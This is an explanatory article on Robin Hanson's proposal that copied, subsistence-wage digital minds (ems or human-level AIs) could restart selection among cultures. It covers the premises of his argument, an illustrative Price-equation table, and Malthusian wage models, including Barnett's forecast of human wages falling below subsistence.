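# Copied Digital Minds as a Way to Restart Cultural Evolution

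## Digital minds and the proposal in outline

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, has argued since about 2024 that the values and norms most of humanity now shares are getting worse at keeping societies alive. Bad customs used to bring famine, plague or conquest on a society, and the customs of its rivals spread in their place. This seldom happens to rich, peaceful and closely connected societies. Hanson has looked for ways to restore some of this selection, and one involves minds that run on computers. If such minds became cheap to copy, very numerous, poor, and free to settle on their own values, competition among them might again favor customs that last, which he calls restarting cultural evolution.

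### Ems, human-level AI and copying

An em, short for brain emulation and called an "upload" in older writing, is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Ems are hypothetical. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) describes the basic recipe for making one. Researchers learn to identify the brain's small working parts, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and to model how each part's state changes as signals reach it. They then take one brain apart and record which parts it has, what state each is in and how they connect. Finally, they run the combined model on a computer, with some kind of eyes, ears and hands so that it does not go mad. If the model of each part is good enough, the em should respond to the world much as the original brain would have.

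Copying a brain this way does not require understanding how it thinks. Hanson compares it with porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the program's language can do without knowing how the program works. He expects a good enough model to exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states survive small disturbances, so a slightly inaccurate model should still behave like the person. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that non-local effects of quantum gravity play an important role in the brain, which would prevent the method from working. Hanson thought that extremely unlikely.

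Hanson argued in 1994 that an em must act as if it feels, since it acts like the original, and that many people would therefore believe it does. Most of the argument about culture does not depend on whether ems actually feel anything, because an em with no inner life could still take a job and pass on a custom. But the question does matter when judging whether a world full of ems would be a good one.

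Human-level AI is an artificial system, not copied from a brain, that can replace a human worker in nearly every job. In 1994, this meant its makers had to design its abilities from scratch. Ems and AIs differ most in what they want. An em starts with one person's memories, skills and attachments, regardless of what its makers would have preferred, while the makers of an AI may have much more control over what it wants. A commenter on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias took this to an extreme, imagining a housekeeping AI that wants only to clean and a future of pristine houses with nobody in them.

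*Digital mind* here means either an em or a human-level AI, where the difference does not matter. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) use the term more loosely in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, applying it to minds of various kinds and degrees of sophistication, only some of which might be sentient.

For Hanson's purposes the difference seldom matters, because anyone with the hardware and the file could copy either kind of mind already trained. A human child needs years of upbringing and then has to learn a trade, whereas a copied em starts out knowing everything the original knew. The copy and the original diverge only as their experiences differ. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes the commercial use, which is to train one em for a job and then copy it a million times. The same would hold for a human-level AI. The supply of skilled workers would then depend on how fast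 factories could make computers and who was willing to pay for them, rather than on how many children people had twenty or thirty years earlier.

A copy clan is all the copies descended from one original mind. Hanson expects clans to differ enormously in size, with most wages going to the thousand or so most productive, each known by a single name such as "John". He also expects clan members to trust one another more than relatives or identical twins do today, so that clans would borrow money, bear legal liability and bargain over pay as units. A clan is defined only by descent, so its members may share a culture with many other clans or be split between several cultures. A clan can also do well while the culture around it fails, which is a problem for the later form of the argument.

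### From uploads to cultural drift

Hanson's 1994 essay, published in the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, already contained about half of the present proposal. He argued that values evolve when parents pass them on and some parents have more offspring than others. This is slow in humans because a few centuries span only a dozen or so generations, and the modern world changes too fast for selection to catch up. Copying would remove the lag, because new minds could appear as quickly as somebody could pay for them. A copy would also take on its original's values far more reliably than a child takes on its parents' values. The evolution of values would once again be what Hanson called "a powerful force in human history".

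Hanson's 1994 essay describes selection among individual minds, while his later work concerns selection among whole cultures. In the essay, each mind holds its own values, a copy inherits all of them, and the lineages with the most productive values take over. Cultures play little part, and Hanson expected the spread of ideas between minds to have even less room to change the outcome than it has among humans. He also didn't think anything needed repair. He mentioned Europe's declining populations and called such conflicts between people's values and growth "a temporary aberration". Thirty years later, low fertility was his main evidence that something had gone wrong.

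*The Age of Em* came out in June 2016, with an expanded paperback in June 2018. Hanson assumed cheap emulation and applied standard results from physics, computer science and economics to work out how emulated minds would earn a living, organise cities and govern themselves. He also sketched his diagnosis of modern culture. He argued that it took strong cultural pressure to turn foragers into farmers, and that people feel less of that pressure as they grow rich, so industrial societies slide back toward forager attitudes and pick up habits that are not adaptive. Here and in everything he has written since, Hanson uses *adaptive* to mean tending to make a culture and those who carry it persist and grow, without implying praise.

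The book also assumes that ems come first, when other AI is less than halfway to human-level abilities. One reader commented on Overcoming Bias that everyone can now see AI is coming first. Hanson is less sure. In a post there on 1 December 2024, *Cultural Scenario Probabilities*, he still judged ems more likely than other AI to bring back strong cultural evolution. The order mattered a good deal to the essay and the book because both depended on a long period in which em labour was worth buying. The argument about culture depends less on the order, since it works with either kind of mind as long as copies are cheap.

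Hanson's index of his writing on culture, *My Culture Posts* on Overcoming Bias, begins with a post on value drift from 21 February 2018. It lists one more post from that year, then none until 31 October 2023, when he asked what would follow if culture were unstable. Entries are almost weekly through 2024. He tells readers to start with *Beware Cultural Drift*, dated 11 April 2024. By "cultural drift" he means change in shared culture that comes from within and that selection is too weak to correct. Biologists use "drift" for random fluctuation, but Hanson explained in a reply to a reader on Overcoming Bias that most of the change he has in mind is not random.

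Digital minds entered this discussion in the summer of 2024, at first as an open question. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, published on Overcoming Bias on 14 July, Hanson reasoned that such minds could make up for a shrinking human population, but that their culture could also drift, because minds made in our image would get their norms from their culture, as humans do. He expected that poverty would greatly strengthen selection among them. Cheap communication would push them toward a single world culture, though the upheaval of the transition might push them apart, since different groups would handle it differently. He saw no reason for them to be inherently less prone to drift, and he feared that humans would control them too tightly for them ever to have separate cultures.

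Four weeks later he was firmer. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, posted to Overcoming Bias on 12 August 2024, he named digital minds as the most likely way to fix the culture that now dominates the world, but added that they would probably arrive too late. The phrase "freed Malthusian human-level AIs (or ems)", from his *Culture Status Report* of 2 December 2024 on the same blog, best sums up the proposal. The minds are *freed* if they are allowed to multiply and develop independent cultures. They are *Malthusian* if their population can grow faster than output, so that income per head falls to subsistence. The post also describes two alternatives. In the first, small, fertile, inward-looking groups such as the Amish replace the present civilisation. In the second, governments commit themselves to some sacred long-term goal that a collapse would defeat. Hanson gives the digital minds proposal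 somewhat worse odds than the first alternative.

Hanson's enthusiasm has risen and fallen since. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he describes himself as "a bit more optimistic", because people who would never let capitalism run more of their own lives seem readier to let it run the lives of AIs. In *AI is Acceleration*, on the same blog, he argues that culture will have to become adaptive again eventually, with or without AI, and that selection among AIs or ems on subsistence wages could make this happen sooner. Yet digital minds are only one of the fixes he considers, and in another post there he names deliberate steering of culture as the most promising kind. He has continued to write on the subject, publishing *Don't Other AIs* on 25 September 2026 and another post on cultural drift on 4 October.

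### The argument in six premises

Hanson spreads the reasoning over several posts. Put in order, it needs six premises.

1. Selection on group-level culture has become too weak. Group-level culture means the norms, values and status markers that a whole society shares and that individuals cannot easily vary alone. A family can try a new recipe and drop it. It cannot by itself try out a new idea of what earns respect, so a bad idea of that sort disappears only when the societies that hold it shrink or fail. Hanson thinks this now happens too rarely, and that the surviving societies are too alike.
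2. Digital minds arrive before innovation stalls. Hanson expects the world's population to fall within decades and innovation to dry up with it, and in August 2024 he reckoned that about seventy years' worth of progress remained. If nobody has built digital minds by then, the next chance may be centuries away.
3. Copying drives their wages to subsistence and their numbers up fast. The subsistence wage of a digital mind is pay that just covers the hardware, energy and upkeep needed to keep it running, and while pay stands above that level somebody gains by making another copy.
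4. This selects among whole cultures. Poor minds live near the edge, so a society whose customs waste resources or invite conflict loses members and ground to one whose customs do not.
5. They are free to form their own cultures. If owners or laws hold digital minds to human customs, competition has no new customs to sort.
6. The result is worth wanting. Hanson holds that we should want all our descendants to flourish, digital ones included, and that neither humans nor digital minds can do so for long on culture's present course.

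The third premise belongs to economics. The second combines a forecast about technology with an economic claim that fewer people means less innovation. The first and fourth belong to the theory of cultural evolution, which studies how culture changes through variation, transmission and the differing success of variants. The fifth is political, since it depends on what voters, owners and governments will allow. The sixth is ethical. A labour economist could be right about the wages of copied workers without knowing what would happen to their customs.

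The step from the third premise to the fourth looks like the weakest. Competition for jobs selects among workers, and so among copy clans. That was enough for the 1994 essay, which placed values inside the copied mind, but the 2024 argument concerns values that a whole society shares. If every clan lived within one world culture, poverty would determine which clans got work but leave the shared norms unchanged. A reader on Overcoming Bias made a related complaint about the word "adaptive": an AI can be well adapted to capitalism, earning money for its owner and so getting copied more, without helping a culture spread or its human members survive.

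Politics also affects more of the argument than the fifth premise suggests. Hanson predicts that wages will fall only if regulation allows it. In his post on AI as a solution to drift, he describes two ways in which public feeling could block the proposal. People who love AIs too much might shield them from the market as they shield themselves, in which case the third premise fails. The fifth fails if people who fear AIs bind them by law to human culture. Hanson hopes the public will regard AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic", but that would be difficult for an electorate that had just lost most of its jobs to them.

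The sixth premise depends largely on the word "descendants". Discussing *The Age of Em* on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan complained that Hanson treats ems as the descendants of his living readers, and that this is a philosophical position with no basis in social science. The first five premises don't settle whether Caplan is right. Someone who accepts all five and agrees with him would expect cultures run by strangers to dominate the world soon, and may well see that as a reason to stop them.

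## What it means for cultural evolution to stall and restart

The first premise is that selection on group-level culture has become too weak, and its terms come from the science of cultural evolution. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder defines culture as any information that people pass on by teaching or imitation, including cooking techniques, programming languages, norms and religious beliefs. Vallinder illustrates variation, transmission and differing success with the length of hunters' arrows. Hunters in one community use different lengths, some lengths bring in more game, and the other hunters copy whoever brings in the most.

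Genes come almost entirely from two parents, but a hunter can learn from anyone, including people his own age, so a good arrow design can spread within a generation. Learners tend to copy what most people around them do, and they pay special attention to prestigious people. They may also improve on what they copy before passing it on, which researchers call guided variation. These processes can eliminate bad arrow designs without any community failing or any hunter dying.

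### Selection in cultures and selection of cultures

Hanson thinks this ordinary kind of cultural evolution is working very well. In an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he sorts behaviors by how many people have to change together. One person can try a new song, and one firm can try a new tool, but other behaviors vary only between nations, or hardly at all. One example is selling organs, which he says only Iran allows. If organ sales are a good idea, people elsewhere can't learn this by trying them. For the practice to spread, Iran would have to do so well that other countries copied it.

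Such rules are part of group-level culture, which Hanson compares with the features that define a species. Animals of one species can differ in many ways but must share enough features to breed with each other, so those shared features improve mainly when some species flourish and others die out. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that better norms likewise need "selection of, not in, cultures".

A large, well-connected society is good at finding and spreading better tools because each invention reaches more people, but group-level culture improves faster in a world of many separate societies, since each society is a single trial. Hanson believes that selection among species has mattered more in biology than selection within them, because more of today's life descends from the many small species in fragmented habitats such as rainforests, rivers and coral reefs. When asked how much more, he said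 only that the difference was substantial and that he would have to go back to the papers.

The interviewer also doubted that cultures have boundaries as clear as those of species. He pointed out that the finance departments of two companies may have more in common than the finance and engineering departments of one. Hanson agreed that the relevant scale varies by behavior. A farmer might share her marriage customs with her valley, her laws with her nation and her views on schooling with most of the world, so cultures are harder to count than species.

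### Hanson's drift and random drift

Vallinder uses "cultural drift" as biologists use "drift", to mean random fluctuation. In a small group, a skill can vanish because the only two people who had it died before teaching anyone. Among billions of people, such accidents mostly cancel out, so drift could hardly explain a worldwide change in family size.

Hanson uses "drift" in its everyday sense, as when a leaf drifts down a stream. He treats the term as tentative and has also tried "slapdash culture". Some of what he describes is close to random drift. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift* he argues that people often copy norms in abstract form by inferring them from what others do, and that each person infers something slightly different. The errors might cancel out if everyone learned from many independent examples, but people often learn norms from the same few films, songs and historical events,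 so an error there can reach millions of people at once.

Culture can also move steadily in one direction without any society gaining from it. Lewens's *Cultural Selection* describes a group of researchers around Dan Sperber in Paris who study what they call cultural attraction. They think people seldom copy exactly, but instead reconstruct what they have seen using their own tastes and background knowledge. Where people share tastes, their versions tend to change in the same direction. One member of the group, Olivier Morin, argues that Renaissance portraits came to face the viewer more often partly because people in general, including babies, prefer faces that look at them. This change didn't depend on some cities outlasting others. Hanson's older idea that people drift back toward forager attitudes as they grow rich is a similar kind of explanation.

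### Four parameters over three centuries

On Hanson's account, four quantities determine whether selection can keep culture adaptive:

- selection pressure, or how much a society gains or loses by having better or worse customs;
- variety, or how many different cultures there are;
- the rate at which the environment changes;
- the rate at which cultures change from within.

He compares the problem to driving too fast in fog, where a driver who can't see the bends in time to slow down will go off the road.

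He estimates that in 1700 most people lived in peasant communities of about a thousand, and that there were hundreds of thousands of these communities. Empires took taxes and conscripts from them and otherwise left them alone. Villagers mostly tried to live as their parents had. They were close to starvation, so a village with a harmful custom might fail, and its neighbors would absorb what was left. The world economy doubled only about once in a thousand years, so customs had a long time to adapt to economic change.

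Since then, nation-states have merged the villages into one or two hundred national cultures, often by force, each with a common language and a single market. Hanson thinks the world's elites have mostly merged these into one over the last century. The interviewer objected that religious and conservative people still have more children than others. Hanson replied that two cultures, or even ten, are very few compared with hundreds of thousands. He counts differences in food, dress or favorite films only if they affect who survives.

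Hanson argues that selection pressure has fallen because the remaining cultures are rich, healthy and at peace. The First World War destroyed Austria-Hungary and suppressed parts of Austrian culture, but few cultures have died that way since. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, about fifty times faster than before. Since about 1900, cultural elites have also admired people who set out to change culture. Hanson attributes this partly to high schools, which created a youth culture by putting teenagers together. In his surveys, the young win at least three-quarters of cultural conflicts with the old.

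The direction of these changes is plausible, but their sizes are guesses. Asked about an index of global variety, Hanson said the hard part is deciding how much weight to give each difference. His estimate of selection pressure is the least secure of the four because he focuses on war and famine. Vallinder, following the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, lists five ways in which groups compete: violent conflict, differing survival rates, migration, differing birth rates, and imitation of successful groups. Wealth and peace weaken the first two, but cheap travel and mass media make it easier than in 1700 to join a more attractive society or copy its institutions. Hanson names differing birth rates as one of the strongest remaining selection pressures, but he gives no estimate for migration or imitation.

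Falling fertility led him to the subject. He noticed that roughly half a dozen cultural trends, such as later parenthood and the belief that children need a great deal of attention, were all reducing births, and he wondered why so many had the same effect. In 2024 he called fertility the "clearest proof" of biologically maladaptive drift. But in *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* he says the "primary evidence" of a problem is how the four parameters today compare with those of centuries ago. Low fertility is one bad outcome, and he thinks the state of the parameters will lead to others even if births recover.

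He has much less evidence for those other outcomes. The same post lists 32 trends of the last few centuries, from the abolition of slavery to weaker kin ties, and reports polls on which are likely to be maladaptive. To his surprise, respondents worried about complex law and tolerance of mental problems. Few worried about medical spending, which he has long criticized. These polls can't establish that a trend shrinks the societies that adopt it.

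### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after George Price, whose paper on selection and covariance appeared in *Nature* in 1970, makes it possible to state the first premise exactly:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

For each culture, let z be its score for some custom, and let w be the number of people who carry the culture at the end of a period divided by the number who carried it at the start. A bar marks an average over everyone alive at the start, so w̄ is the growth of the whole population, and Δz̄ is the change in the average score. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when cultures with higher scores grow faster. Δz is the change in one culture's score during the period, and E(wΔz) is the average of those changes, with more weight given to cultures that grow faster.

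The equation is an accounting identity. Each culture ends the period with the score z + Δz and with w people for every one it had before, so the new average score is E[w(z + Δz)] / w̄. Subtracting the old average and multiplying by w̄ gives E(wz) − w̄z̄ + E(wΔz), where the first two terms are the covariance of w and z. Because the equation is an identity, it holds for any population, whether or not the custom caused the growth. For example, a village that stores a lot of grain might grow because it has good soil.

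Hanson does not use this equation to make his argument, and the mapping below is only an illustration with invented numbers. It has three villages of 1,000 people each, and z is the percentage of the harvest that villagers are customarily expected to store in case of a bad year.

| | Poor and varied | Rich and varied | Poor but alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage stored (z) | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20, 30 | 19, 20, 21 |
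| Growth of each village (w) | 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 | 0.98, 1.00, 1.02 | 0.96, 1.00, 1.04 |
| Change within each village (Δz) | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Selection among villages, Cov(w, z) | +2.67 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Change within villages, E(wΔz) | −1.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Change in the average (Δz̄) | +1.67 | −2.87 | −2.97 |

In the first column, a famine strikes. Every village has grown a little careless about storage, but the careful village gains 400 people and the careless one loses 400, so the average person stores more than before. In the second column, which represents Hanson's view of the present, the villages are rich and the careful one grows only slightly faster. Carelessness also spreads more quickly, and nothing offsets it.

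In the third column, famine returns to villages that have become nearly identical. Each extra point of storage raises growth by as much as in the first column, but selection has almost no effect because the villages barely differ. In general, the covariance equals the variance of z multiplied by the average gain in growth from one more point of z. The gain per point corresponds to Hanson's selection pressure, and the variance to his variety. If either is close to zero, increasing the other helps very little.

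Change from within a culture belongs to the second term. A changing environment has no term of its own, but the second term also covers it if z measures how well a culture's customs suit present conditions. New conditions then lower every culture's score even if its customs stay the same.

Cultural evolution restarts, in this sense, when selection among varied cultures again improves the fit between customs and conditions more than changes within cultures and in their surroundings worsen it. It makes sense to compare these effects over the time conditions take to change noticeably, which could be short for digital minds. Hanson thinks their economy might double every few months, so he judges selection and drift among them relative to that faster pace.

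By this definition, poverty alone would not be enough. Hanson groups his possible fixes by the parameter they would change, and he puts "Malthusian AI" under selection pressure. In the interview he said that AI descendants would plausibly fix only one of the four parameters, "and that may not be enough". He expects their environment to change even faster than ours, and he sees no guarantee of more variety or less admiration for cultural activists. *Four Culture Fixes* predicts that AIs would still suffer cultural drift until they found deeper solutions. The table supports his view on one point, because if the poor and varied villages of the first column had slipped by three points instead of one, their average would have fallen by 0.33 despite the famine.

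A restart would not necessarily make societies better at surviving, either. The lecture notes *Does Culture Evolve?* warn against assuming that selection produces adaptation by definition. They quote a 1988 paper by Rogers to the effect that there is no reason to expect adaptation from selection that fails to raise average fitness. Suppose z is spending on weapons and the best-armed village takes land from the others. The first term is positive and the average village arms itself more heavily, but all the villages may be poorer and more fragile than before.

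### What "adaptive" counts

*Hanging on to the Edges* points out that measuring selection requires identifying the individuals in the population, knowing which descend from which, and having traits to measure in them. This is manageable for arrows or animals, but for cultures, the question of which descend from which leads directly to the dispute over what Hanson means by "adaptive".

Births and deaths leave the rich and varied villages with 980, 1,000 and 1,020 people. If 40 people then move from the careful village to the careless one and adopt its ways, the totals become 1,020, 1,000 and 980, and the selection term changes from +0.13 to −0.13. Careful storage is therefore adaptive if we count children but maladaptive if we count followers. Modern urban culture presents the same difficulty on a large scale, because its members have few children but it attracts many recruits.

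Researchers distinguish biological fitness from cultural fitness. Lewens notes that Henrich mainly asks how habits of learning affect people's survival and reproduction, which doesn't require a notion of cultural fitness. The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) criticizes Hanson for merging biological and cultural descent, because he defines "genes" as whatever parts of a creature code for its behavior and that of its descendants. By that definition, ideas are genes too. The post asks which kind of descent he means when he calls AIs our descendants, since they will probably inherit our ideas but not our DNA.

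In *Four Culture Fixes*, Hanson proposes measuring the influence that today's groups will have in a century or two, "both via DNA and culture", but he does not say how to weigh the two if one grows while the other shrinks. When a reader pressed him for a definition, he replied that biology has one that does not mention DNA, and linked to several that ChatGPT had written. The reader complained that these left open whether the lineage was the culture or its members' genes, and Hanson did not settle the point. He argued to another reader that people are biological, and that nobody's other goals for their lineage can succeed if the lineage dies out.

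Digital minds add a third count, profit to an owner, because w depends on what a copy earns when a company pays to make it. The DNA half of Hanson's measure no longer applies, because software has no genes. A restart among digital minds would therefore have to mean that cultures spread or disappear according to how many minds carry them, regardless of what happens to human families. This is narrower than Hanson's original problem, that humans were having too few children.

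### Has selection stopped?

Some of Hanson's readers point out that modern culture outcompeted the peasant cultures he admires for their variety, and argue that, judging by its number of followers, it must be among the most adaptive cultures in history. Hanson replies that a culture that doesn't replace its members may spread for a century and still be headed for extinction, and that the longer people want their culture to last, the more they must attend to whether it is adaptive.

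That answers the objection about the future, but the history raises a problem for Hanson's account of how variety was lost. He says that governments integrated their markets to grow rich and to beat their enemies with larger armies. So competition among states helped destroy the village cultures, and strong selection pressure produced the sameness he regrets. The equation gives a reason to expect this. In the first column of the table, one round of selection cuts the variance among villagers from 66.7 to 59.6, because more of them now follow the winning custom. Strong selection removes the differences it acts on unless something keeps producing new cultures. A population of poor digital minds would face the same problem, and Hanson has no settled account of where their variety would come from.

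*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk he gave in 2024, argues that if small, fertile religious groups eventually replace liberal societies, selection is working as it should, and only people who like liberal societies have reason for regret. In a reply there, a commenter who is evidently Hanson accepts most of this. He compares us to Romans who loved their culture and should have wanted to stop the Christians from replacing it, and adds that the fall of such a global culture would be widely destructive. On this reading, cultural evolution has not stopped. Change inside cultures overwhelms selection among them within a generation, but differences in birth rates may matter more over several centuries. Hanson wants selection to work sooner, and on customs he would be sorrier to lose.

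In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after the conversation, the interviewer found something circular in Hanson's wish to protect parts of a maladapted culture from natural selection, since resistance to selection is supposedly what made the culture maladapted. Hanson's answer in the interview was to choose the few things one values most and combine them with customs that make a society grow. He hopes open inquiry can survive that way, but he was not convinced that capitalism, for example, would favor it.

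A companion post to *Are AIs really our descendants?* denies that fertility has drifted at all. It argues that ideas and genes compete for the same limited time and energy. When people got most of their ideas from relatives, an idea that prevented its carriers from having children tended to die with them. Now people get most of their ideas from outside the family, so an idea can succeed by diverting effort from raising children to spreading the idea. If this is right, strong selection among ideas within each society causes low fertility, and that selection would belong to the equation's second term. Hanson could accept this mechanism and keep his conclusion, which requires only that selection among societies be too weak to undo the damage. But the mechanism would give him another reason to doubt that digital minds would escape the problem, because they could pass ideas to one another even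 more easily than we do.

Evolutionary mismatch is a third explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* gives the example of a taste for fatty foods, which helped people when fat was scarce and harms them now that it is cheap. Similarly, desires for sex and status once led to children but may no longer do so where people have contraception and long careers. Such a mismatch comes from rapid change in the environment, one of Hanson's four parameters, and requires no drift in values.

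### Correcting culture without selection

Selection matters less if societies can notice their mistakes and fix them. One reader argued to Hanson that cultures that handled famine and plague badly once had to die out before customs improved, but scientists can now develop a better crop or a new vaccine before any culture dies. In the equation, deliberate reform could make the second term positive, so average customs would improve even if every culture grew at the same rate.

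Hanson accepts that this is possible. In *Rational Culture* he imagines people who treat the values they grew up with as provisional. They would study past cultures, estimate which values are likely to last under future conditions, and change their own to match. He thinks they might improve culture far faster than "dumb natural selection". But he finds almost nobody willing to do it. Even self-described rationalists mostly accept their culture's values and look for better ways to achieve them. Unlike a vaccine, which serves a goal people already have, Hanson's reform would require them to give up some of their goals.

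His evidence that governments cannot do the job is thinner. He points to China, whose leaders know that births are falling and have more power over their citizens than most, yet are doing far less than is needed. One government's record on one problem is weak evidence of what others might manage once the harms of low fertility are plain. Vallinder gives a different reason for the same caution, citing Henrich's view that people are bad at designing institutions and do better to let different ones compete. He allows that design may one day outperform cultural evolution.

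Hanson's favorite remedy is futarchy, a form of government he designed in which betting markets guide the choice of policies. He would use it to pursue a sacred long-term goal, such as settling a million people in space. After 25 years, futarchy is only now undergoing small trials. If it worked, a society could correct its norms without poverty, without waiting for its neighbors to fail, and without needing digital minds.

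## Why cheap copying pushes wages to subsistence

Hanson's proposal depends on most digital minds being poor, because he relies on poverty to make bad customs harmful again to those who follow them. His reason for expecting this poverty comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than total output. A village with a better plow eats well for a while, and more of its children survive. Those children farm the same land, so each extra worker adds less grain than the one before, and food per person falls until parents can raise only enough children to replace themselves. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson argues that self-copying digital minds would also end up near subsistence.

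Humans escaped the Malthusian condition because output began to grow faster than the population. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) explains that before the Industrial Revolution, farmland was scarce and technology improved too slowly to make up for crowding. Afterwards, innovation outpaced population growth and wages rose.

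Births also limit how fast a human population can grow. Hanson noted in 1994 that the Hutterites, an American religious group, had averaged nine children per family for a century. That rate multiplies a population by four and a half each generation, but every child still takes almost two decades to become a worker. He reasoned that if economic growth kept accelerating, it would soon exceed the fastest rate at which people can have babies. Income per head would then have to rise until raw materials or new ideas ran short. Copying digital minds removes this limit on population growth.

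### The contract lawyer

In the same essay, Hanson imagined an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her. Somebody offers to pay to have her copied. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with none of these. Hanson thought she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living.

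Suppose contract lawyers earn $100 an hour, and one of them thinks $5 an hour would be enough for a copy of her, including the cost of running it. The copy can borrow the price of its computer and body, repay the loan out of its wages, and still live on more than that minimum. The lender might be the original lawyer, or an investor who takes a share of the copy's earnings. Her feelings about copies could change the $5 figure but not the reasoning. She might accept less because she would enjoy the company, or demand more because each copy competes with her for work.

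Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so fees fall a little. Another copy is still worth making at $80 an hour, and even at $20. She and her copies stop only when pay falls to the least they will accept. By then a lawyer who insists on $50 has no clients, even though more contract lawyers are working than ever before, a large fraction of them copies of one woman. This would happen even if most ems refused to copy themselves. Hanson's argument requires only a few who agree, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep their pay high.

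The same reasoning applies to trades that no em has learned. If pay in a trade exceeds an em's minimum by more than the cost of learning the trade, a lender can profit by financing a copy who intends to learn it. Hanson expected the early stages to be slow and uneven, though. Ems without good bodies would threaten programmers' jobs before janitors' jobs. New workers learn most jobs by watching colleagues, who would at first be human and slow. A thousand copies of one mind may also lack the variety that creative work needs. But he thought standardized workers could have an advantage in contract law, where they could share a reputation.

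Hanson thought wages could stop falling at a limit set by ems' values, where almost no capable em thinks copies are worth making at the going wage. Otherwise they would fall to subsistence, where a lower standard of living would make ems so much less productive that they could no longer afford even that standard. He expected wages to approach subsistence over many rounds of copying, because the ems who accept low pay are the ones who multiply. But he didn't expect ems to become as poor as possible, because rest or friendship that makes an em more productive in the long run would earn back its cost.

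The decision to copy a human-level AI may belong to its owner. Unless legal or moral limits prevent it, the owner will make another copy whenever the income from hiring it out exceeds the cost of running it. The lowest pay the AI would accept doesn't affect that decision, so pay could fall to running costs without a gradual search for originals willing to work for that little.

### A formula for the wage

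Hanson described the end point more exactly in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Once factories can make computers for ems quickly, he said, the wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of three costs. Written per working hour, his rule is:

wage = h + T / (n × H) + p

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for an hour of work, T is the cost of training one em for the job, n is the number of copies made after training, and H is the number of hours each copy works. The last term, p, is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job.

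Suppose hardware costs $2 per working hour, training costs $1 million, and each copy works for 10,000 hours. Leaving out p for the moment, the wage depends on how many copies share the bill for training:

| Trained copies | Training cost per hour | Wage before p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $102.00 |
| 10 | $10.00 | $12.00 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| 1,000 | $0.10 | $2.10 |

Wages therefore fall furthest in trades that employ many people. A specialty with work for only five ems would still have to pay $22 an hour, because only five copies would share the cost of training.

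The competition payoff is needed because training is a sunk cost. If two rival teams each trained a lawyer and then competed for clients, each would gain by undercutting the other as long as its fee stayed above $2, and neither would get its million back. A team that foresaw this wouldn't train a second lawyer unless customers offered something extra. In a large trade the extra could be small. If two teams supplied 500 copies each, both would cover their training at $2.20 an hour, only ten cents more than a single team would need. Hanson gives no general figure for p.

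Copying would remove most of the extra pay that clever, healthy or attractive people earn today. They earn it because they are scarce, but copying could make the best lawyer as plentiful as any other worker. In the passage from *The Age of Em* on Econlib, Hanson infers that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do, since lawyers would no longer cost much more than janitors. He expects wages to become more equal, but not necessarily wealth.

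The $2 for hardware also depends on how much of its time an em spends working. Speed makes little difference, because hardware costs rise roughly in proportion to speed, and an em running twice as fast gets twice as much done. But an em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen has to pay for a whole day's hardware with eight hours' wages. Hanson told io9 that a copy who worked for eight hours and then ended would cost only a third as much per working hour, or about 67 cents in the example. He expected most em workers to be short-lived for this reason. If law or custom required every copy to have evenings off and a retirement, the subsistence wage would be higher.

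### Diminishing returns and human wages

Costs determine the wage only if extra copies actually bring pay down. Barnett explains why they might, using a standard equation for how an economy's output, Y, depends on its technology, A, its labor, L, and its capital, K, meaning factories, roads and machines:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker would add, which here is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as L rises. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If human-level AIs multiply the supply of labor by a thousand and everything else stays the same, the wage falls to about 6 percent of its old level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage doesn't fall, because each worker has as much capital as before.

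Barnett thinks labor could grow faster than capital for a time. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railroad network would take long planning and many permits. But he warns that this simple account is misleading, since AIs could also build infrastructure and do research, which would raise capital (K) and productivity (A).

His longer-term argument relies on land, energy and other necessities that investment cannot increase. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic models, puts the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5 percent. If land enters Barnett's equation with an exponent of 0.05 and the exponent on capital falls to 0.35, a thousandfold increase in both labor and capital lowers wages by 29 percent. For wages to fall to a tenth, both would have to grow by a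 factor of 10^20. Even modest innovation could offset crowding on that scale, although scarcity would lower wages sooner if resources took a growing share of income.

Barnett therefore thinks wages might rise for many years after human-level AI arrives and then fall when innovation runs out. A growing population of AIs would then push wages down, as growing populations of peasants once did. He argues that innovation must run out eventually, because productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

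When people are the only workers, wages below subsistence cause starvation, which shrinks the labor supply and pushes wages back up. AIs could keep working for pay that covers only their energy, even if it is too little to feed a person, so human starvation would no longer stop wages from falling. Barnett adds that comparative advantage does not protect people, because it implies that people and AIs both gain by specializing and trading, but not that people will earn enough to eat. He guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

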